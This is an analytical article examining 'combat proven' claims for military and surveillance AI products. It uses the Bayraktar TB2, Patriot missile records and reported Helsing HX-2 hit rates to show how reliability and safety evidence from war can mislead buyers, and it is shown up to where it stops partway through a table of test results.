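# "Combat Proven" as a Sales Claim for Military and Surveillance AI, and Its Effects on Safety

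## What "combat proven" means and how it enters a purchase

"Combat proven" is a sales claim by an arms seller, or an official speaking for one, that a product has worked in war. "Battle-tested" means the same. Makers of aircraft and guns used the claim long before weapons contained computers. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war in Gaza from 2023, companies have applied it to products that depend on artificial intelligence (AI), such as drones that steer themselves to a target, software that proposes targets to commanders, and systems that match faces. A ministry or police force usually cannot inspect how such a product works, so use in war may be the most persuasive evidence it gets. Whether that evidence helps protect soldiers and bystanders depends on what happened in the war and how much of it the buyer learns.

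The wording of the claim varies. When the drone-software company Auterion announced a joint venture to build autonomous drones for Ukraine and NATO countries, it credited its Ukrainian partner Airlogix with "combat-proven systems". When Swarmer, whose software coordinates groups of drones, announced its plan to sell shares to the public, it said its technology was "rigorously validated in real-world kinetic environments" and had completed more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The announcement gives no figure for failed missions. Trypillian, which launched two new drones in February 2026, applied the term to methods rather than to the drones themselves. It named "combat-proven operational methods" among the drones' main advantages, according to Militarnyi's *British–Ukrainian Company Trypillian Launches VORON-10 and BOMBER-15 Combat Drones*.

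No common standard defines "combat proven," and the experience behind it can be very thin. The Aviationist (2025) reported that two Thai Gripen fighters attacked Cambodian artillery on 26 July 2025, making Thailand the first country to use the Swedish aircraft's weapons in combat. Thailand signed a contract for new Gripens a month later, but it had chosen the aircraft before the strikes, so the fighting does not explain the purchase. Still, the maker could now truthfully tell the next customer that the Gripen has seen combat, even though the strikes used the older C/D model and the model on sale is the E/F, which has a different engine.

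A product can also earn the label through a trial near the front. In June 2026, at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, the Ukrainian company SkyFall presented a new version of its P1-SUN interceptor, a small drone that destroys other drones, with an added AI module that detects, tracks and engages targets. According to Khomenko, the company said this version had already gone through combat testing. Other products sold as "combat proven" have been used for years in thousands of missions. A buyer cannot tell from the label which kind of product is on offer. To find out, the buyer would need the combat record: how often forces used the product, how often it succeeded and failed, in what conditions, and in which version.

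### The steps of a purchase

A state normally starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the product must do. For example, the Indian Navy's request for information on ship-launched loitering munitions (drones that search or wait over an area and then destroy themselves against a target) includes control of up to 10 munitions at once and autonomous navigation where satellite signals are unavailable, according to Naval News' *Indian Navy Eyes 1,000 km Ship-Based Loitering Munitions*. War can influence a purchase even at this stage. Naval News puts the wanted munition in roughly the same class as the Shahed-136, the Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, and a navy that has watched a weapon succeed may well write a requirement for something similar.

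Next, the buyer publishes its needs in a tender, and companies bid. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Drone Capability Coalition* (2025) notice for small reconnaissance drones, bidders first filled in a pre-qualification questionnaire. The ministry then planned to buy and test about ten batches of two complete systems each, with delivery in six weeks. Only drones that met the requirements would be considered for a production contract of about 25 systems a month. A combat claim can help a bidder get through the questionnaire and onto the shortlist. It can help more in an urgent purchase, because a ministry may drop the competition and negotiate directly with the one company whose product is already being used in a war.

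Trials follow, and the most informative kind is operational testing, in which the intended users try the product in realistic conditions and someone other than the seller judges the result. A 2024 British drone notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, allowed up to three months for testing and evaluation before any large production contract. A buyer in a hurry can save most of that time by accepting reports from a war in place of its own trials.

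Some buyers still test a combat-proven system themselves. A source close to the American manufacturer of the Bumblebee V1 told Janes in April 2026 that Ukraine's drone forces had received tens of thousands of the drones, which use AI to pick out possible targets for the operator. The US Army was nevertheless running its own operational assessment of the Bumblebee, for reconnaissance and for defence against other drones. The Army wanted to know how the drone would perform with its own operators and for its own tasks, which seems the right response to a large combat record from a foreign force.

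Qualification follows trials. It is the formal proof that a product meets the buyer's written requirements, and a state normally demands it before buying in quantity. Wartime Ukraine often tests products in combat first, though it has since built official test programmes of its own. By March 2026, Deftak, a Ukrainian maker of drone-dropped munitions that use computer vision to fly to a chosen point, had carried out combat tests but did not yet have contracts or codification (the defence ministry's formal registration of a product for supply), according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deftak Presents Guided Munitions for Drones*. This order is defensible for a country under attack, where delay also leads to deaths, but a peacetime buyer who copies it takes on the risk without the emergency that justifies it.

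The last steps are the contract and fielding, when units receive the equipment, train on it and keep it running. At this stage a buyer may discover that the combat record belongs to a larger system than the one it bought. *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests* (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026) describes foreign interest in Ukraine's interceptor drones, which cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each. Manufacturers told Kullab and Arhirova that supplying the drones was the easy part. The drones also need long-range radars to find targets and crews who know the tactics, so a Gulf state that buys only the interceptors has bought one component of what worked over Ukraine.

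Police forces and intelligence services buy surveillance tools in a similar way, but they usually have no test range or military test agency to support them. The seller's account of how the tool performed elsewhere can therefore have more influence on the purchase.

### Why buyers value combat use

The claim is more than advertising, because combat exposes a product to conditions that are hard to reproduce on a test range. Range tests follow a schedule, with a safety officer present and an opponent who keeps to the test plan, whereas an enemy in war studies the product and changes tactics to defeat it. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation, varies along the front and from month to month, and peacetime regulators seldom allow full-strength jamming near airports and phone networks. Crews in combat are tired, frightened and sometimes half-trained,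 and they repair drones in cellars with whatever parts they have.

Combat has exposed weaknesses that manufacturers had not fixed before shipping. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center study of Pentagon spending, reports that the autonomous drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone and hard to repair, and that fairly basic jamming defeated them. A buyer has good reason to prefer a drone that has survived such conditions to one that has flown only over a desert range in good weather.

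Use in war also shows whether a company can deliver in quantity, which trials of a few prototypes cannot. Oleh Katkov, editor of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, made this point to Kullab and Arhirova, contrasting a mass-produced system that works in combat with "something others only promise to develop". Katkov has an obvious interest in Ukrainian exports, but the distinction is real. Gulf states were firing Patriot missiles worth millions of dollars each at drones that cost around $30,000, and a promising design two years from production would not have helped them.

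A "combat proven" claim influences a buyer more when the buyer's own testing is weak, because the buyer has little other evidence to compare it with. Good tests would let the buyer treat a combat record as one source of information among several. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm, and that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

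### The Bayraktar TB2

The Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven armed drone from the Turkish company Baykar, is the best-known case of a combat reputation leading to exports. The case is a useful baseline because AI plays little part in it, the aircraft changed slowly, and outsiders could see many of its successes and losses.

Turkish forces first used the TB2 in 2016 against Kurdish armed groups, and later over northern Syria. In 2019 and 2020 the Tripoli government in Libya used it against General Haftar's forces. It destroyed air-defence vehicles and supply columns, but its losses were heavy. Shephard's *Bayraktar TB2*, a market analysis, estimates from the number lost that the Tripoli side had about 20 aircraft.

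In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and its defence ministry regularly published video from drones of their missiles striking Armenian tanks and guns. The footage made the TB2 famous but left out most of what a buyer would want to know. Péria-Peigné (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, notes that Azerbaijan had only around 20 TB2s and used them together with Israeli Harop loitering munitions and with civil aircraft converted to remote control, which served as decoys for Armenian air defences. The TB2s moved on to ground forces once the sky was safer. Péria-Peigné judges the TB2's performance average for its class, and reports that during the purges after the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish government removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the drone's command link. Anyone who relied on official accounts would have been less likely to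 hear of that fault.

Baykar made its first export sale, to Qatar, in 2018. By October 2021 it counted 13 buyer countries (Daily Sabah 2021), and in January 2026 it reported TB2 export contracts with 36 countries (Baykar 2026). Contract counts can include countries that have not yet received their drones. In December 2023, when the company cited 33 export countries, Crisis Group (2024) found Turkish drones of any make in the arsenals of at least 26 states, with seven more awaiting delivery.

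It is hard to say how much of this growth the combat reputation caused. The TB2 cost less than $5 million, came with fewer political conditions than Western equipment, and had the Turkish government's diplomatic support. Qatar bought it before the wars that made it famous, and Ukraine's army signed its first contract in 2019. Still, Péria-Peigné finds that Baykar used the publicity from Ukraine to step up its marketing, and the jump in buyers after 2020 fits that account.

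In early 2022, Ukraine's TB2 drones struck Russian columns on the way to Kyiv and ships in the Black Sea. Russia then organised its air defences and electronic warfare, and by 2023 Ukraine had largely withdrawn the TB2 from attack missions. Colonel Volodymyr Valiukh of Ukraine's military intelligence told a conference that October that it was "hard to find situations where to use them". Defense News (2023) reported that the last flight he had observed lasted 30 minutes, compared with the manufacturer's figure of 27 hours. Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, replied that the drones still flew daily to track targets, and company logs seen by Defense News supported his account. Some strikes resumed in 2025. Altman (2025), in *Ukraine’s TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again*, attributes them to a gap in Russian air defences, opened by Ukrainian attacks on radars and missile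 launchers in Crimea and Kherson.

So the TB2's results depended above all on the state of the enemy's air defence. Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh showed what the drone could do against weak or badly coordinated defences, and that may have been all the evidence needed by a country like Togo, which bought it to watch a border. The record was much less relevant to Poland, which ordered 24 in 2021 and might have to fight Russia.

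### What AI changes

Even the modest lesson of the TB2 is harder to draw for a product built around AI, because it is less clear which version of the software the combat record describes. A company can send new software to drones at the front every week. The airframe and the name stay the same, but the part that recognises a tank or holds a course under jamming may behave differently from the version that flew last month. Swarmer advertises that data from its combat missions feed its machine-learning models. If so, the software it offers today is not the software that flew most of the 100,000 missions. The current version may well be better, but it may also have a fault that no earlier version had.

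Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* coverage presents the constant wartime revision of drones in response to the front as Ukraine's advantage as a future exporter. Fast revision is valuable to someone who is fighting, but each revision makes past combat results weaker evidence of how the current product will perform. A seller who advertises both a long combat record and weekly improvement should therefore tell the buyer which version produced which results.

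Training data cause a different problem. Engineers teach a program to identify tanks by showing it many labelled images rather than by writing rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then tends to do well on scenes that resemble those images but can do badly on others, with no outward sign that a scene is unfamiliar. A model trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields learns about both the vehicles and the fields, so its error rate could be quite different in a desert or against an army whose trucks look like civilian ones. An engineer can often work out a mechanical part's limits from its design, but a buyer mostly has to find a trained model's limits by testing it.

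Software errors are also hard to see from outside. A crashed TB2 leaves wreckage that volunteers photograph, but a drone whose software overlooks a vehicle under a net may leave no visible sign of the error. The Bumblebee's AI identifies possible targets and the operator chooses from them, so an operator who never sees the hidden vehicle on the list has no reason to report a mistake. A false alarm can also go unnoticed if the missile destroys the evidence and the unit logs a hit. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve, have the same problem. Toh and Ayoub warn that the people who should check the proposals may become too willing to accept them, in which case their approval is weak evidence that the software was right. They also question whether the Pentagon can get the data it would need to monitor proprietary systems. If it can't, the seller may have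 the only usable record of the errors, or there may be no such record.

### Reliability and safety

"It works" can mean that a system is reliable or that it is safe, and a combat claim tends not to distinguish between them. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to the system's users and to bystanders.

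A hypothetical loitering munition that strikes the object its software has selected in 95 of 100 flights is highly reliable by that measure. If ten of those 95 objects were civilian cars, it is also dangerous, but the 95 percent figure does not show this. Whether hitting a civilian car counts as a reliability failure depends on how the buyer wrote the requirement. "Hits the selected target" does not cover how the target was selected. "Hits military vehicles and nothing else" does, but then someone has to find out what each munition hit. A weapon can also be unreliable but fairly safe, for bystanders at least, such as a drone that drops into an empty field whenever it meets jamming.

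Combat claims are mostly about reliability. Sellers cite missions flown and targets destroyed, partly because armies collect and publish these numbers. The makers of Ukraine's interceptors, for instance, talk about the Shaheds they have shot down but not about where the debris fell. Statistically, even the mission counts often provide weaker evidence of reliability than their size suggests.

Spyware, software that secretly copies messages and location from a phone, shows the gap most clearly. Most of it is not AI and works by exploiting flaws in the phone's programs. Like drone makers, its sellers argue that agencies have used the product against real terrorists and criminals and that it works. It may work very well, but it would work just as well on a journalist's phone.

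## How much a combat record proves about reliability

Outsiders seldom get to audit a combat record, but a congressional committee, government auditors, a panel of physicists and two university researchers all studied the American Patriot missile's performance in the 1991 Gulf War. The success rate that officials had announced turned out to be unsupported. Patriot crews depended on software much as users of military AI do, although nobody sold the system as AI in 1991. A computer tracked the target, guided the interceptor and displayed a probable kill.

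### The Patriot in the Gulf War

The US Army built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and adapted it in the late 1980s to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991 Iraq fired lengthened versions of the Soviet Scud missile at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries "engaged" about 44 of them, which means only that a battery launched at least one interceptor at each. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush visited the factory of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* cited the speech 19 months later, by which time both the Army and Raytheon had substantially reduced their claims.

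The Army lowered its reported success rate for the Patriot missile in the Gulf War from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May 1991 and 59 percent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed. The last figure represents 26 successes in 44 engagements, with rates of about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and about 40 percent in Israel. The Army had high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in only about 11 of the 44 engagements.

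The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined those 11. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of all engagements, or four Scuds. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data placing a Patriot close to its target. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well the system performed, not that the remaining Patriots had missed.

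The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The display of a probable kill was a poor substitute because it meant only that the interceptor had exploded about where the computer expected. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead.

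Evidence from the ground was not much better. When no damage was reported, the Army counted this in the Patriot's favour, even though some units had never looked for any. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the House Committee on Government Operations' report on its 1992 investigation, describes a key damage study as the work of one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks late, often after others had filled in the craters. On several occasions, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. Staff from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon calculated a success rate from this material. The Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis.

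Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for independent evidence in television footage. A Patriot warhead sprays metal pellets and is lethal only within about 5 to 10 metres. Postol identified 31 intercept attempts and judged 24 to be clear misses, some by more than a kilometre. In the other seven, the fireball covered the Scud, so a hit was possible. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993), a later and fuller analysis, found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed even one Scud warhead.

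The Army told Congress that it knew the Patriot had been operationally successful but had no scientific proof, because the system had been used in a war and not on a test range. Critics of the video method objected that a television camera records 30 frames a second and a Scud can travel up to 70 metres between frames, so an explosion right beside the missile may appear to be behind it. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts in government, industry and universities thought footage of this quality could not settle the matter. The auditors therefore declined to endorse either side's number.

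Sullivan and colleagues examined the objections one by one and found most of them weak. Lewis and Postol, the two MIT researchers, had allowed for the gap between frames by using it as their unit of measurement. An error of one frame can turn a 50-metre miss into a possible hit, but not a miss of several hundred metres. Lewis and Postol scored between 27 and 29 engagements and counted at least 26 failures, whereas the Army's final figures implied only 18 failures in the entire war. The two counts cannot both be right, even if every Patriot that was not filmed succeeded. The panel did not re-measure the tapes, and one member had reservations about how Lewis and Postol identified the warhead among the debris. *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a published rebuttal, argued that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a verdict of failure.

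Israel's former defence minister and its wartime chief of staff both said afterwards that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence as a whole suggests that the Patriot destroyed a few warheads at most. The 96 percent figure was only a guess, though the people who announced it may well have believed it.

Raytheon kept making the sales claim after the audits. The Register (2004) quoted its description of the Patriot as "combat proven during Operation Desert Storm" (the Gulf War). Other weapons also had inflated records. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) reviewed the air campaign and found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

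### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, the improved Patriot did much better. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

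In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the battery was mistaken for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board traced the shootdowns to a chain of failures and said that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. It did identify several weaknesses. The radio system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly had worked very poorly. Batteries had little contact with other air-defence units. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That arrangement makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people are too slow, but in this war the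 coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq sent nine missiles into the defended areas. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of mistaken identity was likely to kill someone. (The same arithmetic causes trouble when police search for one wanted face among thousands.)

The Board recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), went further and urged crews to run the system manually. According to the briefing, peacetime exercises and tests in the region had already shown that the Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. This dangerous fault did not appear in its excellent interception record.

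### Selective reporting

Most drone sellers offer only video, which is less evidence than the Army offered in 1991. Suppose a nearly useless drone hits its target in only 5 percent of sorties. The chance that it misses 100 times in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Over 100 sorties, the manufacturer therefore has about a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one hit to film.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the value of such a film:

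odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the drone is good ÷ chance of the evidence if it is bad)

Suppose a buyer thinks a drone is equally likely to be good, with a hit rate of 80 percent, or bad, with a hit rate of 5 percent. The seller has flown 100 sorties and shows the buyer only the best one. A good drone is practically certain to hit at least once in 100 sorties, and a bad one has a 99.4 percent chance of doing so. The seller is therefore only about 1.006 times as likely to have a hit to show if the drone is good, so seeing one should raise the buyer's confidence that the drone is good from 50 percent to 50.1 percent.

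If the buyer instead chooses one of the 100 sorties at random and its footage shows a hit, the ratio is 80 to 5, or 16, and the buyer's confidence should rise to 94 percent. The two films might look identical, and the difference in confidence comes entirely from who chose the sortie.

A compilation of ten hits is more impressive, but its value as evidence depends on how many sorties the drone flew. A bad drone that hits on 5 percent of sorties has only about a 3 percent chance of scoring ten or more hits in 100 sorties. In 1,000 sorties it would average 50 hits, so ten clips would be easy to find. The footage that made the Bayraktar TB2 famous in 2020 was released without the total number of sorties flown.

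A published hit rate is better evidence than a video because it has a denominator, but it depends on how the unit counts flights with unknown results. A drone that loses its radio link just before impact, for example, sends back no picture of the result. If 100 flights produce 40 confirmed hits, 20 confirmed misses and 40 unknown results, the hit rate is 40 percent when the unit counts the unknowns as misses, 67 percent when it leaves them out, and 80 percent when it counts them as hits. This is one reason to be careful with published rates, which can differ widely even for a single drone model, as they do for the HX-2 from the German company Helsing.

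Who assesses the combat record also matters. Sullivan and colleagues concluded from the Patriot that the manufacturer and the programme office should never be the only ones to study a new weapon's performance after a war. However honest and competent they are, they have too much at stake.

### How many uses are enough

If a seller reports everything and there have been no failures, the buyer can still work out how unreliable the product might be.

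Call the true failure rate p, and assume for now that each use is independent of the others. The chance of no failure in one use is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n uses is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, there would have been a more than 95 percent chance of at least one failure. Because there were none, the buyer can rule out such a rate at 95 percent confidence. For the nine missile engagements of 2003, counting the probable success as a success, the bound is 28 percent. Nine successes in nine engagements are therefore compatible with a system that fails more than a quarter of the time.

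A shortcut works for larger n, because p is then small and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives np ≈ 3, since the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So after n uses without failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 uses without failure, the rate is probably below about 3 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses without failure.

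One failure raises that requirement to about 4,700 uses, and a second raises it to about 6,300. An army that uses cheap drones by the thousand can reach these totals, but an expensive missile, or software that a headquarters consults a few times a day, may not reach them for years.

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To estimate a death rate of about this size to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have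 to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take roughly 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has nearly reached the smaller number. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. Waymo compares its cars with a stated human benchmark, and federal rules require it to report its crashes to a regulator. Most combat claims have no such benchmark or reporting requirement. However, the cars drove only on urban roads that the company had mapped beforehand, as Quartz (2026) noted, so the record would be weak evidence of their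 safety on an unmapped mountain road.

The assumption that missions are independent deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If one unit flies 3,000 missions along the same stretch of front against the same jammer, the missions are closer to one test repeated many times than to 3,000 separate tests. A different jammer might defeat nearly every flight. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used the safety system of a nuclear power plant as an example and found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. When results depend on one another, software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to complete a long trial without failing.

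In their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) report that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence in a system after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. Intuitively, an unbroken run of success can be a sign that the trials were too similar to reveal anything. A buyer who reads of thousands of successful missions should therefore ask how many places, seasons and types of jamming they covered.

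### Changed versions and conditions

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, uses the term "proven in use" for field experience that can count as evidence. Roughly, the experience must involve the same version of the product in a similar use, with a record of its failures and enough exposure to support the claimed reliability. The standard was designed for industrial equipment, such as a valve controller that may run unchanged for years, and not for drones. It is still a good test for claims like Swarmer's, which advertised more than 100,000 combat missions.

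A "combat proven" claim is strongest as evidence of how much a system has been used. If 100,000 missions had passed without failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. But only missions flown by the version on sale count. If the current software has flown 500 missions without failure, the upper bound is 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent. A buyer cannot calculate these bounds without knowing how many missions failed.

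The same-version condition is the hardest for AI products to meet because manufacturers revise them so often. Patriot's defenders used this point in their rebuttal to Lewis and Postol, calling the dispute nearly irrelevant because the Patriot had undergone two major upgrades after the Gulf War. That argument is reasonable, but if the upgrades made the misses of 1991 irrelevant, they made the successes irrelevant too, and Raytheon could hardly go on citing the war as proof.

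Sellers sometimes say that they have fixed a fault and that the record should start afresh, but repairs can fail or introduce new faults. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the record is more lenient than keeping all of it, even though restarting discards the earlier successes along with the failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the more cautious assessor keeps the whole record, including the failure, and assumes that the repair changed nothing when deciding how much more testing the software needs.

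Whether two uses of a system are similar depends on details that no brochure would mention, such as how long the system has been running. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected the area never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program lost a little precision whenever it converted that count. The error grew for as long as the computer stayed on. After eight hours, it shifted the area of sky in which the radar looked for a Scud by about 55 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the shift had reached 687 metres, so the radar was searching in the wrong place.

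The designers had expected the Patriot to move often, run for only a few hours at each site, and face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. A buyer could not have learned of this fault from any number of successes during short runs. The Army also modified the software six times during the conflict, so the Patriot's Gulf War record covers several versions of the system.

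The good results of 2003 also need careful interpretation. According to the Defense Science Board, the Iraqi missiles of that year were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight, though their short range and the large areas to be defended made the task harder. A state that expects attacks by faster missiles, or by dozens at once, would be relying on a record set under easier conditions.

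An engineer applying IEC 61508 would also examine the record of failures, asking how users reported faults and whether a fault could go unnoticed. In war, faults can nearly always go unnoticed, because crews have little time to fill in forms and a destroyed drone cannot send back data on why it crashed. An army may also classify its failure records because an enemy could use them. A buyer can sometimes see such records under a secrecy agreement. If neither the seller nor the army that used the product can produce them, even long experience in combat does not count as proven in use.

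### Harm that nobody counts

The friendly-fire deaths of 2003 entered the Patriot's record because air forces notice when an aircraft fails to return. They knew who was flying and where, and several official investigations followed. When a loitering munition strikes a farmer's van, usually no institution with access to the munition's data is looking for the van. The family knows what happened but does not know which company's software selected the target.

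Records of civilian deaths leave a serious gap in the evidence on military AI. Organisations that count these deaths can often establish the place and date of a strike, and sometimes the type of weapon, but seldom the model, and hardly ever the software version or whether a person or a program picked the target. Without those details nobody can calculate a product's rate of wrongful strikes, and an absence of reports is almost no evidence of how many occurred. Treating that absence as evidence of reliability would repeat the Army's mistake in 1991, when it took a lack of reported damage in unsearched desert as proof of interceptions.

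A weapon can reliably hit the wrong targets, so counting hits more carefully would not show how often it does. To measure that, investigators would have to examine a sample of strikes, preferably a random one, including those the unit recorded as successes. They would need access to the strike sites, which they often cannot get during a war, and the cooperation of an army that may be reluctant to find out.

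A buyer who sees a high hit rate and no reported civilian deaths has learned something about how often the product hits its targets, but very little about how often it kills civilians. This does not mean the product is dangerous, because the seller may have a system that is very good at avoiding civilian deaths and no way to prove it.

### What combat shows better than a range

Despite these problems, engineers learned things about the Patriot from the Gulf War that peacetime testing had not shown them. The Iraqi modifications made the Scuds unstable, and many broke apart as they fell. Warheads spiralled down in front of a cloud of fragments, and the batteries fired at least 45 percent of their 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. Testers can only reproduce threats they know about, and they were unlikely to have anticipated an improvised missile with faults that its own builders had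 not intended.

Combat also produces far more trials than a missile range can. Sullivan and colleagues, who harshly criticized the Army's statistics, still agreed with this and thought the wartime engagements were more realistic than range tests. They proposed treating combat as an extension of testing, with technical specialists in the unit to collect data while the crew fought. They also praised how quickly the Army and Raytheon changed the software to cope with Scuds that broke up in flight.

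Combat is especially good at exposing unknown faults, because a single failure can reveal one, while thousands of successes may be needed to rule one out. But someone has to record how the system performs. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February 1991 the Army learned from the data that the radar's search window drifted after eight hours of running. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

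## Helsing's HX-2: one drone, very different hit rates

The HX-2 is a loitering munition from Helsing, a Munich company that has worked on AI for Europe's armed forces since 2021. It weighs about 12 kilograms and, by the company's figures, flies up to 100 kilometres at about 220 kilometres an hour. Its reported hit rates range from 36 to 100 percent. Helsing calls the drone "Ukraine-proven", and Germany has chosen the HX-2 for the armoured brigade it is stationing in Lithuania.

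Helsing used the war to market the HX-2 from the start. In the press release that introduced the drone, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and credited this to its extensive experience in Ukraine (Helsing, 2024). But according to the same release, only the "core technology" was in use there at the time. Helsing first supplied Ukraine with a simpler drone, the HF-1. Odessa Journal identifies the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy as Helsing's partner on that model.

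Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) describes the three software functions that set the HX-2 apart. The drone navigates without satellites by comparing images from a camera on its underside with stored maps. Its target recognition software picks out and classifies objects by their appearance and surroundings. Its onboard terminal guidance software steers it through the last stretch to a target, even after the radio link has failed.

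The drone can carry on alone only after the operator has seen and confirmed a proposed target, which requires a working video link. Jamming that cuts the video before the operator confirms the target can ruin the attack, however good the terminal guidance is.

### The reported results

Helsing says written test reports document its results, but the public has had to rely on leaks, officials and the company itself. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* relays press reports of a secret German trial and a later statement by General Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reprints a POLITICO report on internal data from the German defence ministry. Kyiv Post recounts a ministry presentation that Bloomberg obtained. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2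 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) repeats figures from the news site Axios. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a video by the Ukrainian state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media.

| Place and date | Tester | Result | Source | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | German armed forces | 17 hits in 17 launches | Kohanets and Frolova | No known dispute |
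| Donbas, Ukraine, 2025 | Ukrainian forces | 5 hits in 14 deployments (36%) | POLITICO | Helsing: too few flights to judge |
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | Ukraine's 14th Regiment | About 25% of drones able to launch | Kyiv Post | Helsing denies a high failure rate at take-off |
| Altmark, Germany, reported December 2025 | German armed forces | Above 90% for HX-2 and Virtus; launches not given | Kohanets and Frolova | No known dispute |
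| Pabradė, Lithuania, May 2026 | US Army | 15 hits and 2 near-misses with 17 drones | Litnarovych | No known dispute |
| Ukrainian front, date not given | Ukraine's 59th Brigade | About 80% hits; launches not given | DraftIDF | No known dispute |

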